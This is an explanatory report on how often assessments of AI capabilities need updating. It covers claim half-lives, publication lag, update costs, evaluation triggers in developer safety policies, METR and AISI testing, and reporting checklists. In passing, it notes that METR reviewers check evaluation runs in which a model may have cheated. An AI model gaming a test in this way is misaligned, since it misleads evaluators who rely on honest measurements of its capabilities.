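If the claims in an assessment have a half-life of six months, an average of 43% of the latest edition's claims are still valid when editions are yearly, and 67% when they are quarterly. These figures assume that each edition comes out two months after its evidence cut-off, the date after which it takes in no new evidence. With that delay, the average cannot exceed 79%, however often the assessment is updated. The six-month half-life is an example from the previous section, not a measurement, so the tables below also cover shorter and longer half-lives.

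### How search engines keep their copies fresh

A search engine answers questions from stored copies of web pages. The pages change without notice, and the engine can't check them all constantly. In *Synchronizing a Database to Improve Freshness*, Cho and Garcia-Molina (2000) worked out how often to revisit them. They defined freshness as the share of copies that match the original pages, averaged over time. An assessment of AI has much the same problem, because people go on reading an edition while the systems it describes change.

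Cho and Garcia-Molina assumed that each web page changes at random moments but at a constant average rate, a pattern called a Poisson process. To check this, they downloaded about 720,000 pages from 270 popular websites every day for four months in 1999. The gaps between changes fitted the assumption well, and *A Scalable Crawling Algorithm Utilizing Noisy Change-Indicating Signals* (2025) describes it as still the most standard assumption.

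With the constant monthly risk from the first section, here written $r = \ln 2 / h$, a claim that was correct at the last update still holds $t$ months later with probability $e^{-rt}$. Averaging this over an update interval of $I$ months gives the freshness:

$$F = \frac{1}{I}\int_0^I e^{-rt}\,dt = \frac{1-e^{-rI}}{rI}$$

If the time between updates equals the average time a claim stays valid, only 63% of an assessment's claims will be valid on average, because some fail soon after an update and stay wrong until the next one. Keeping 80% valid requires updating about twice as often. If claims have a half-life of six months, that means updating every four months instead of every 8.7.

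The formula assumes that each update corrects every claim that has failed. It also doesn't account for failures clustering around new releases. If releases come at unpredictable times, the formula should still be about right on average over many editions, but a single edition could do much better or worse.

### What a two-month lag does

A search engine can use a page as soon as it has downloaded it, whereas an assessment goes through writing, review and printing first. If this publication lag is $L$ months, a share $2^{-L/h}$ of the claims still holds on the day of publication. The average share of valid claims while an edition is the latest one is therefore

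$$V = 2^{-L/h}\cdot\frac{1-e^{-rI}}{rI}$$

With yearly editions, a half-life of six months and a lag of two months, $rI$ is 1.386. Without the lag, average freshness would be 0.75/1.386, or 54%. The lag multiplies this by 0.79, which gives 43%. Over the year, freshness falls from 79% on publication day to 20% just before the next edition.

The table gives the average share of valid claims for four half-lives, all with a two-month lag.

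| Updates | 3-month half-life | 6-month half-life | 12-month half-life | 60-month half-life |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yearly | 21% | 43% | 64% | 91% |
| Half-yearly | 34% | 57% | 75% | 94% |
| Quarterly | 45% | 67% | 82% | 96% |
| Monthly | 56% | 75% | 87% | 97% |
| Upper limit | 63% | 79% | 89% | 98% |

Yearly updates are more than enough for claims with a five-year half-life, but even monthly updates leave nearly half of the claims with a three-month half-life wrong. No single interval is right for an assessment that contains both kinds.

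The average age of the evidence, which is the lag plus half the interval between editions, gives a good estimate of the share of claims that are still valid. Going from quarterly to monthly editions lowers the average age by one month, and so does cutting the lag from two months to one. With a six-month half-life, either change raises the share of valid claims from 67% to 75%. Cutting the lag may well take less work, since monthly publication needs eight more editions a year. With monthly editions and a two-month lag, the team would also always be working on at least two editions at once.

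A two-month lag between the end of writing and publication is realistic for a large assessment. The 2026 edition of the *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio and colleagues) took about that long. Writing for the first edition (Bengio, 2025) ended on 5 December 2024, and the report was published in January. In between, OpenAI announced results for its o3 model, including a breakthrough on an abstract reasoning test that Bengio and many other experts had until recently thought out of reach. He added a note asking readers to bear in mind that AI had gained capabilities since the writing ended.

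Medical researchers have found it hard to be that quick. *Cochrane's COVID‐19 Living Systematic Reviews* (De Silva, Turner and McDonald, 2025) covers 25 "living" reviews, which are evidence summaries meant to be kept up to date. Cochrane, a leading publisher of medical reviews, produced them during the pandemic. The median time from searching for studies to publication was 152 days, or five months. With that lag and a six-month half-life, quarterly editions would keep only 47% of claims valid, fewer than half-yearly editions would with a two-month lag.

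The true lag can be much longer if an assessment relies on papers that tested old models. The newest model in a typical 2026 paper was about 17 months old when the paper was published. Suppose an assessment repeats claims that were right when that model came out, without checking newer models, and then takes another two months to write and review. If the claims have a half-life of six months, only 11% of them would still hold when the assessment is published. The 79% limit applies only if somebody has checked the claims against the best models available at the cut-off.

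### Should the fastest-ageing claims get the most attention?

Cho and Garcia-Molina proved that checking web pages in proportion to how quickly they change is never better than checking them all equally often, and is worse whenever the pages change at different rates. They had expected proportional checking to be better, and it also seems the natural way to check claims that go out of date.

They explain why with an example of two web pages, one that changes nine times a day and one that changes once a day. If a search engine can make only one visit a day, visiting the slower page keeps its copy up to date for an extra quarter of a day on average. Visiting the faster page adds an average of only a thirty-sixth of a day, because that page will soon change again.

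The same calculation works for claims about AI. Suppose an assessment has equal numbers of claims with half-lives of 3, 12 and 60 months, and the team can make an average of one check per claim per year. The table compares four ways of distributing those checks among the claims, leaving out the publication lag.

| Plan | 3-month claims | 12-month claims | 60-month claims | Share valid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
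| Everything equally often | every 12 months | every 12 months | every 12 months | 66% |
| In proportion to speed of ageing | every 5 months | every 21 months | every 104 months | 58% |
| Mostly the fastest claims | every 4.6 months | every 60 months | every 60 months | 54% |
| Best possible | every 8 months | every 11.5 months | every 23 months | 68% |

The best plan checks fast-ageing claims more often, but it beats the simple yearly plan by only two percentage points. If the team could make only a third as many checks, the best plan would leave out the three-month claims altogether. Similarly, the optimal policy for checking web pages may often leave out pages that change too frequently, according to *Online Algorithms for Estimating Change Rates of Web Pages* (2020).

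This result depends on treating every claim as equally important. In a doctoral thesis, Cho works through an example with six pages, three of them twice as important as the others. The fastest-changing ordinary page gets no visits, but an important page that changes just as fast gets the most visits of the six. A claim that AI can't yet help someone carry out a serious attack may be very important and also go out of date quickly, so it could be worth checking more often than anything else in the report.

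If the aim is to limit how long wrong claims stand uncorrected, instead of how many there are, even the fastest-changing pages should get some visits, but not many more than slower ones. In another of Cho and Garcia-Molina's examples, one page changes five times as often as a second but gets only 30% more visits.

### Adding the cost of an update

More frequent updates always raise the share of valid claims, so the case for stopping somewhere has to come from their cost. Let each update cost $C$, and let $s$ be the monthly harm if every claim in the assessment were wrong. When updates are frequent compared with the half-life, the average share of wrong claims is about $rI/2$, ignoring the lag. The total cost per month is then

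$$\frac{C}{I} + \frac{s\,r\,I}{2}$$

The first term falls as the interval gets longer and the second rises. Setting the derivative to zero gives the best interval:

$$I^* = \sqrt{\frac{2C}{s\,r}}$$

*An Optimal Trade-off between Content Freshness and Refresh Cost* (Ling and Mi, 2004) derives a formula of the same form for stored web content. The best interval varies with the square root of the half-life, so halving the half-life shortens the interval by a factor of about 1.4 rather than 2. If yearly publication was the right choice for an organisation and claims now go out of date twice as fast, it should publish about every eight and a half months.

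The formula stops working when updates are expensive. In Ling and Mi's model, the harm from missing a change grows without limit until the next refresh, so there is always a best interval. Here the harm can't exceed $s$, because once every claim is wrong the assessment can't get worse. The approximation $rI/2$ has no such limit and exceeds 100% for long intervals.

The next table compares the formula with the exact answer for a six-month half-life. It gives the cost of an update in months of complete staleness ($C/s$), so "2" means the cost of one update equals the harm from two months with every claim wrong.

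| Cost of an update | Formula | Exact, no lag | Exact, two-month lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2.9 months | 3.3 months | 3.8 months |
| 1 | 4.2 months | 5.0 months | 5.8 months |
| 2 | 5.9 months | 7.9 months | 9.3 months |
| 4 | 8.3 months | 13.5 months | 16.9 months |
| 8 | 11.8 months | 36.7 months | never |

The formula always gives too short an interval between updates, though the error is tolerable when each update is a small burden. A lag makes the best interval even longer, because each update loses part of its value before anyone can read it. With a two-month lag, the exact answer is never to update if the burden of an update outweighs the harm from about seven months of complete staleness.

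Even the rule about halving the half-life fails when updates are expensive. If an update costs as much as four months of staleness and the half-life drops from six months to three, no update is worth its cost, whereas the rule would shorten the best interval from 17 months to 12. The team would do better to make updates cheaper, cut the lag, or write claims with larger margins so that they last longer.

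Nobody has measured $s$ for an AI assessment, and it must vary widely. A wrong benchmark score in a background chapter may harm no one, while a wrong statement that models can't help with cyberattacks could leave a company unprepared for them.

### The case against frequent updating

Many updates to systematic reviews leave the conclusions unchanged. Bashir, Surian and Dunn (2018), in *Time-to-update of systematic reviews relative to the availability of new evidence*, followed 682 Cochrane reviews from 2010. By June 2017, 293 had been updated. Of the 204 updates that again combined trial results for a main outcome, only 8 (4%) reported a changed conclusion. *Time to Update and Quantitative Changes in the Results* cites other studies in which 3% to 9% of updates changed a review's results and conclusions. It also warns that Cochrane's policy of updating every two years might waste resources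 on some reviews.

This argument is weaker for subjects that move quickly. Among the COVID-19 reviews in De Silva and colleagues' study, 12 had at least one update, and 6 of those reported changed conclusions. AI probably resembles COVID-19 more than ordinary medicine in this respect. *AI is advancing far faster than our annual report can track* (Bengio, Clare and Prunkl, 2025) reports that the share of a set of real software vulnerabilities that leading models could reproduce in one attempt rose from under 10% to almost 30% in roughly the first ten months of 2025.

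Early results can also be wrong, as METR's revised time horizon for Claude Opus 4.6 and OpenAI's withdrawn mathematical manuscripts show. A team that revises its assessment after every announcement will sometimes have to reverse itself.

The ratio of mistaken to justified revisions is worst when a team frequently checks claims that age slowly. Suppose a team checks 20 claims every month, and each check has a 2% chance of wrongly overturning a claim that still holds. If the claims have a half-life of six months, the team will make about 26 justified revisions a year and 4 mistaken ones. With a half-life of 60 months, it will make about 3 justified revisions and 5 mistaken ones. Checking those slow-ageing claims once a year instead would reduce the mistakes to about one every three years and still catch nearly all the real changes. The 2% is an assumption, but the same pattern holds for any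 error rate.

Reviewers' time also limits how often an assessment can be updated. More than 100 experts contributed to the 2026 International AI Safety Report. Outside specialists read early drafts, and then an international panel, senior advisers, companies and civil society groups commented on a combined draft. Repeating this process every quarter would be very hard. Teams that work that fast check their work less thoroughly. One researcher interviewed for *The evolution and adaptation of evidence synthesis during the COVID-19 pandemic* recalled that often only one person selected the studies and only one extracted the data, because there was no time for a second person to check.

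Teams also struggle to keep living reviews updated. Thirteen of De Silva and colleagues' 25 living reviews never received an update. Six of the 25 had promised one every four to six months, but only one of those kept to its schedule. Authors blamed lost funding, editorial delays and fading commitment as the pandemic went on. In a survey of 76 living reviews, described in *Scope, Prospects, and Limitations of Living Systematic Reviews in Medical Literature*, 42% of those with a schedule had gone more than three times their planned interval without an update. Missing a quarterly schedule may be worse than keeping a yearly one, because readers will assume that the text is current.

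Finally, readers may not be able to follow constant revision. A government that takes a year to draft a law would see twelve monthly editions, and officials would have to work out whether each change affected the draft. There is less evidence for this objection than for the others. One author of a living review told De Silva and colleagues that not all national policymakers knew about the review and that they treated it as "just another study". This suggests readers didn't notice the updates, but it doesn't show that there were too many.

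### Updating only part of the assessment

A team can avoid much of this work by updating slow-ageing claims less often than fast-ageing ones. In the earlier example with equal numbers of 3-, 12- and 60-month claims, but now with a two-month lag, updating everything quarterly keeps 74% of the claims valid on average. Updating the three groups quarterly, half-yearly and yearly, respectively, keeps 71% valid with 42% fewer checks.

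The plan that concentrated on the fastest claims showed that the team shouldn't neglect the slower ones completely. But the slower chapters could stay unchanged for a year or more, which would reduce mistaken revisions and give readers a stable text to cite. These benefits may be bigger than the small gain in the share of valid claims.

In medicine, *Assessment of a method to detect signals for updating systematic reviews* (Shekelle, Motala and colleagues, 2014) describes a system that judged how far the individual conclusions of 11 reports were out of date. It ranked four reports as high priority for updating, four as medium and three as low. Without such a system, researchers can easily put their effort into updating the wrong reviews. In Bashir and colleagues' sample, the reviews whose conclusions changed had waited a median of 48 months for an update, compared with 33 months for those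 whose conclusions stayed the same.

A team can also search for new evidence more often than it rewrites the text. Butler, Hartmann-Boyce and colleagues searched every month for two years but published only three full updates (*Optimizing process and methods for a living systematic review*, 2024).

The International AI Safety Report added a shorter update in October 2025, *International AI Safety Report 2025* (Bengio, 2025), which covered only capabilities and their implications for risk. It still had 73 authors, so an update with a narrower scope can still take many people to write.

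### What changes if the half-life is wrong?

The last table takes conclusions that hold for a six-month half-life and a two-month lag, and checks them with half and double that half-life.

| Conclusion | 3 months | 6 months | 12 months | Survives? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yearly editions keep fewer than half of the claims valid | 21% | 43% | 64% | Not if the half-life doubles |
| Quarterly editions keep about two-thirds or more valid | 45% | 67% | 82% | Not if the half-life halves |
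| No schedule keeps more than 90% valid | 63% | 79% | 89% | Yes |
| Going from yearly to quarterly gains more than 15 points | 24 | 24 | 18 | Yes |
| Going from quarterly to monthly gains much less | 11 | 8 | 5 | Yes |
| For quarterly editions, cutting the lag by a month gains about as much as going monthly | 12 | 8 | 5 | Yes |
| If an update costs one month of complete staleness, the best interval is about six months | 5.5 months | 5.8 months | 7.1 months | Yes |

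Whether yearly editions are good enough depends on a half-life that nobody has measured. The arguments for moving to quarterly editions before considering monthly ones, and for cutting the lag, are much safer.

The best interval in the last row hardly changes, because two effects nearly cancel. With a shorter half-life, claims fail sooner after publication, which favours more frequent updates. But more of them have failed before publication, so each update is worth less. The cost of an update matters much more. If an update cost as much as four months of complete staleness instead of one, the best interval would be about 17 months for a half-life of either six or twelve months, and with a half-life of three months no update would be worthwhile.

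## Should updates follow a calendar or be triggered by events?

An assessment of AI needs both scheduled and event-triggered updates. New models can make many claims outdated in a day, so events should prompt most updates. But some large changes come without an announcement, so the team should also set a deadline for checking its claims even if nothing seems to have happened.

A fixed interval works well when claims fail a few at a time, because one week is as good as another for an update. Timing matters when many claims fail at once. Suppose a major model comes out every three months and overturns 29% of an assessment's claims, equivalent to a six-month half-life. With a two-month publication lag, quarterly editions scheduled without regard to release dates keep about 68% of claims valid on average. If the team instead tests each new model as soon as it comes out and then stops collecting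 evidence for that edition, the average rises to 80% with the same four editions a year.

If testing takes two weeks, the average falls to 76%. The advantage also depends on claims failing only when a new model comes out, which isn't always the case.

### A jump without a new model

After AISI had reported on Claude Mythos Preview, it received a newer checkpoint, a version of the same model saved later in development. The newer checkpoint completed both of AISI's simulated network attacks. It succeeded in 6 of 10 attempts at "The Last Ones" and 3 of 10 at "Cooling Tower", which no model had completed before. Luck is unlikely to explain the improvement on Cooling Tower. If the older checkpoint had the same 30% chance of success and made ten attempts, it would have failed all ten only about 3% of the time.

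The claim that no model can complete Cooling Tower became false when a newer checkpoint of the best model, under the same name, completed it. A team that retested only when a new model name appeared would have kept repeating the claim, while one that retested every three months would have caught the change after six weeks on average, if it had access to the newer checkpoint.

Outsiders often can't tell that a model has changed. In January 2026, OpenAI accidentally cut GPT-5.2's thinking time, which made the product weaker under the same name. Changes like this can trigger an update only if developers tell evaluators about them.

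### What developers have promised

Nine of the company policies covered in METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* address how often to evaluate models. Anthropic and Google DeepMind both initially based the timing on a mixture of calendar time and "effective compute", which combines the computing power used in training with improvements in algorithms. Tripling both the computing power and the efficiency of the algorithms increases effective compute ninefold.

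Google DeepMind (2024) aimed to test its models for every sixfold increase in effective compute and every three months of fine-tuning, the training that follows the main run. Anthropic's early rule was to test after a fourfold increase or three months. Compute triggers have the advantage of prompting tests more often when models improve faster.

The compute triggers would have been slow, though. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) uses ninefold growth a year as an example of a normal pace. At that rate, a fourfold increase takes 7.6 months and a sixfold increase takes 9.8 months, so the three-month rules would usually have applied first. Even growth of 81-fold a year, which would halve those times, would set off the compute triggers only every four to five months.

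Anthropic found it hard to keep to a three-month testing interval. It finished one round of tests three days late because its teams were still refining their elicitation. In October 2024 it extended the interval to six months, saying that the shorter one had made teams prioritize frequent testing over thorough testing and better methods. This is only one company's account, but it supports the worry that very frequent updates lower quality.

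Anthropic's current policy combines a calendar with events. Version 3.4 took effect on 8 July 2026, and Anthropic still listed it as the newest version on 2 December. The company promises a Risk Report every three to six months, covering its models as of a date no more than 30 days before publication. It also promises a separate analysis in two situations:

- when it publicly releases a model significantly more capable than all those whose risks it has already analysed in public
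- within 30 days of deciding that a model it uses internally could pose significantly greater risks from misalignment or automated research than those models

Google no longer assesses its models at a fixed interval. Under its *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), it does a full assessment before first releasing a new frontier model outside the company, though it can make an exception for low-risk releases, such as those to a few trusted testers. After further training, it tests various checkpoints for a material change in capability, using general benchmarks and sometimes lighter versions of its risk tests. It repeats the full assessment if the change could undermine its reasons for considering the risk acceptable. Version 3.1, from April, is the latest that Google DeepMind lists.

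Google's rule could catch a jump like the one in Mythos Preview because it applies to checkpoints as well as new models. Its weakness is that Google decides what counts as material, and the rule sets no date for a second look if that judgement is wrong.

The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI also uses events to trigger assessments. Developers who sign it run lighter evaluations at trigger points during development and a full risk assessment before a model goes on the market. They must repeat the full assessment before updating the Model Report, in which they inform regulators of the model's risks. In the code's *Safety and Security Chapter* (2025), developers also recognise the importance of continuously assessing whether their safeguards work.

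The rules also need updating. A statement published alongside the code, reproduced in *AI Act Documents*, recommends reviewing the chapter regularly, for example every two years, so that developers know what to expect. Anthropic, which can change its policy at any time, issued five versions between February and July 2026.

### Independent assessments

METR updates its results page whenever it has an estimate it considers reliable. From March 2025 to May 2026, it added new models on 15 dates, an average of 31 days apart. The longest gap was 72 days. The delay between a model's launch and its addition to the page was 15 days for Claude Opus 4.6, 25 days for Claude Opus 4.5 and 36 days for GPT-5.4.

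METR publishes its broader reports less often. One of its progress reports covers March to June 2026. During that period, METR also published its first Frontier Risk Report, based on access to the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. According to Metavert, the risk report came out on 19 May and covered the four weeks to 16 March. That 64-day lag is close to the two months assumed in the previous section.

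The International AI Safety Report comes out yearly. Bengio and colleagues said they added a shorter update in October 2025 because AI was advancing much faster than an annual report could track. The update came about eight and a half months after the first edition and three and a half months before the second.

The table applies the previous section's formula to these schedules, again with a six-month half-life. It assumes that each update checks every claim, and leaves out Anthropic's off-cycle analyses.

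| Schedule | Interval | Lag | Claims valid on average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's Risk Reports, most frequent | 3 months | 1 month | 75% |
| Anthropic's Risk Reports, least frequent | 6 months | 1 month | 64% |
| International AI Safety Report, yearly only | 12 months | 2 months | 43% |
| International AI Safety Report, with the October update | 8.5 months, then 3.5 | 2 months | 55% |

The October update raised the average by 12 points, but only for the claims it covered. Publishing it halfway between the two editions would have added only two more points. Anthropic's figures are based on the longest lag its policy allows, so a shorter lag would raise them.

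### How each trigger can fail

A major release is the easiest trigger to observe, but it happens often. Anthropic and OpenAI together release about eleven flagship models a year, many of them small improvements. Somebody has to decide which ones justify an update, which is hard to know before testing them.

Updating only after a jump on a capability index filters out small improvements. At the pace of progress between Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5, a trigger set at five points on the Epoch Capabilities Index would fire about every three and a half months, and more often if progress sped up. But the index can't move until somebody has run enough benchmarks on the new model. Because the index averages many skills, it could also miss a jump in one of them, such as hacking.

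A crossed risk threshold matters most for safety, but people can disagree about when it has happened. One of Anthropic's thresholds concerns AI that automates research. The company counts it as met if it observes or expects a doubling in the rate at which AI capabilities improve, plausibly in large part because of that automation, so that even faster progress seems likely. Anthropic has revised the definition twice since February and says the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize".

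On 9 November 2026, Anthropic judged that its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, had not met this threshold, though it was uncertain. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that a day later the company stated in a filing for its share sale that it had met the threshold, based on the future models it expected and its overall rate of progress. The two statements are compatible because the first is about a single model and the second is about the company's research. If meeting the threshold triggered an update, the second statement would have led to one and the first would not.

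The trigger may also have fired late. In METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), the reviewers agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risks from its models as of 15 July were low, but they thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the early warning threshold. If this was the threshold in the November filing, the announcement could have come almost four months late.

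Anthropic has sometimes avoided the problem by using a simpler trigger. In February 2026, it judged that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed an earlier version of the threshold, but found that crossing it was getting harder to rule out. It published a report on the model's sabotage risk anyway, because it had promised one for every future frontier model clearly more capable than Opus 4.5. Showing that one model is clearly more capable than another is much easier than showing that research is going twice as fast.

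Another option is to set an alert below the dangerous level. Google calls this an alert threshold, and intends it to show that a model may reach the critical level before the next full assessment. The longer the interval between tests, the lower the threshold needs to be. If time horizons double every 4.3 months and the dangerous level is 40 hours, the threshold should be about 25 hours for a team that tests every three months and about 15 hours for one that tests every six.

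These distances assume smooth progress. METR's estimated horizon for Opus 4.6 was 2.4 times its estimate for Opus 4.5. A jump of that size from just below the 25-hour alert would take a model to nearly 60 hours, well past the danger level, without a warning in between. METR's estimates for both models are very uncertain, but Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) also lists sudden changes in capability among the limitations of its analysis. The alert therefore needs to be set further below the danger level than the average trend suggests, or models need to be tested before every release.

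A saturated test can also be a trigger, because claims based on it need new evidence. But a team relying on the test may see no further jumps and assume that nothing has changed. On 8 May, METR warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. That warning was still the last logged update to its results page on 6 October, by which time Anthropic and OpenAI had released five more flagship models. METR published its new task set on 20 November, more than six months after the warning. A team waiting for a new figure on that page would have missed some of the year's fastest progress.

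### How much testing is possible?

METR needs at least one to two weeks to estimate a time horizon, and spends little of that time running the test. The staff first arrange access to the model, try it on a small set of practice tasks and choose suitable agent software. They then start about 1,000 runs, which would take a day if nothing went wrong, but they often have to restart because equipment fails or tasks need fixing. Finally, reviewers examine runs in which the model may have cheated.

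At one to two weeks per model, testing eleven flagship models one after another would take 11 to 22 weeks a year. This is manageable, but testing a second checkpoint of each would double the time, and the total leaves out Google, Meta, the Chinese developers and every smaller model. METR skips some releases because of this workload, and prioritizes models for which its results will help assess the risks of autonomous AI.

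Reviewing a whole risk assessment takes longer. METR published its review of Anthropic's August report on 5 November, 16 weeks after the date of the models it discussed. Anthropic had released Claude Fable 5.1 in the meantime, and Fable 5.2 followed four days later.

A team can save much of the work by running a few quick tests on every new model and checkpoint, and starting a full evaluation only when the results change enough to cast doubt on a published claim. Google's lighter tests work this way. The quick tests should consist mostly of tasks that the previous best model failed, because easy or saturated tasks would miss important jumps in capability.

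### Writing claims that last longer

Better wording can reduce the number of claims that become false between updates. A durable claim names the model, the test date and the elicitation, and states what result would overturn it. For example, "AI can't carry out a complex network attack" could become:

When AISI first reported on Claude Mythos Preview, no model had completed AISI's Cooling Tower test, a simulated attack on a small network without active defences, within the limit of 100 million tokens per attempt. One completion by any model would make that finding out of date.

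The first sentence will always be true. The last one lets a reader who hears about the newer checkpoint see that the limit has moved without asking an expert to reinterpret the study. It also gives the assessment team a specific event to watch for.

Adding dates and names to claims doesn't make the evidence newer. An assessment made up entirely of dated statements could stay accurate for decades while becoming less informative about the AI its readers use. A team that words its claims carefully still has to update them, but readers are less likely to be misled between updates.

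Authors can also leave a larger margin. In February 2026, when METR estimated the best horizon at 12 hours, the claim "AI fails most 24-hour tasks" was one doubling, or 4.3 months, from becoming false. "AI fails most 100-hour tasks" was about three doublings, or 13 months, away. By November, press accounts reported a horizon of about 40 hours, which would overturn the first claim but not the second. However, the second claim is less precise about what AI could do in February.

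### Iacono's six practices

Iacono proposes a routine for researchers that covers the whole life of a paper:

1. State whether the main claim describes one moment, current abilities, a product's behaviour or a longer-lasting effect on people and institutions.
2. Publish "Model Facts", including the exact version, test dates, prompts, settings, tools and number of repetitions.
3. When a journal accepts the paper, add a note on newer models and which conclusions they might affect.
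4. For claims that are both important and likely to change, choose in advance a small set of cases to rerun on a newer model.
5. Leave the original analysis intact and publish any rerun as a dated addition, even if it reverses the conclusion.
6. Set a date or event for the next review, and report results in the past tense with the version and date.

He leaves the size of the rerun to the researchers, since it should depend on the task and what is at stake. A small rerun can overturn a claim that AI can't do something. Suppose earlier models failed all 20 cases in the set. If a new model can solve 15% of such cases, the rerun has a 96% chance of producing at least one success. But 20 cases are too few to estimate the success rate precisely. If the model can solve half of such cases, the measured rate could be 20 points too high or too low.

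Iacono followed the routine in his own paper. He stopped collecting evidence on 17 July 2026, then added a note ten days later explaining why two new Google models didn't affect his results. He set the next review for 17 July 2027, or earlier if he expands his sample or new evidence changes the framework.

### The VERSIO-AI checklist

VERSIO-AI, a 13-item checklist from Gringras and Salahshoor, focuses on what a paper discloses about its tests. Its three core items are the exact model version, the level of capability the paper makes claims about, and whether the model's reasoning mode was on. The claimed level of capability should match the model tested, so a study of a cheap model shouldn't draw conclusions about the best AI available. Another item covers sampling settings, which affect how much a model's answers vary between runs.

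Gringras and Salahshoor estimate that the checklist's three core items would take about 500 characters, or two sentences, in most papers. They suggest that journals require these items at submission and that reviewers check whether the tested set-up supports the conclusions. They also want research funders to pay for access to newer models, because a checklist can't help a team that can afford only old models.

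Medical researchers have several reporting checklists for AI, covering areas such as clinical trials and prediction models. Gringras and Salahshoor designed VERSIO-AI to supplement these, or to be used alone for the common kind of study that tests an existing language model on a practical task. The September 2026 version was open for comments for 60 days, and they expected the items on claimed capability and sampling to change.

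### Is there evidence that either works?

No study has yet shown that either proposal keeps claims accurate for longer or helps readers make better decisions. Iacono describes his framework as unvalidated and says it is an open question whether small reruns predict the results of full ones. Gringras and Salahshoor found six papers that are good examples of the disclosure they want. This shows that researchers can report such details, but not that readers draw better conclusions from them.

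A follow-up audit planned for the second quarter of 2028 will show whether papers have come closer to the frontier, but not whether the checklist was responsible, because cheaper access to models or new journal rules could have the same effect. Researchers could get a quicker answer by giving doctors or officials the same abstract with and without the three core items, then asking these readers what they think current AI can do.
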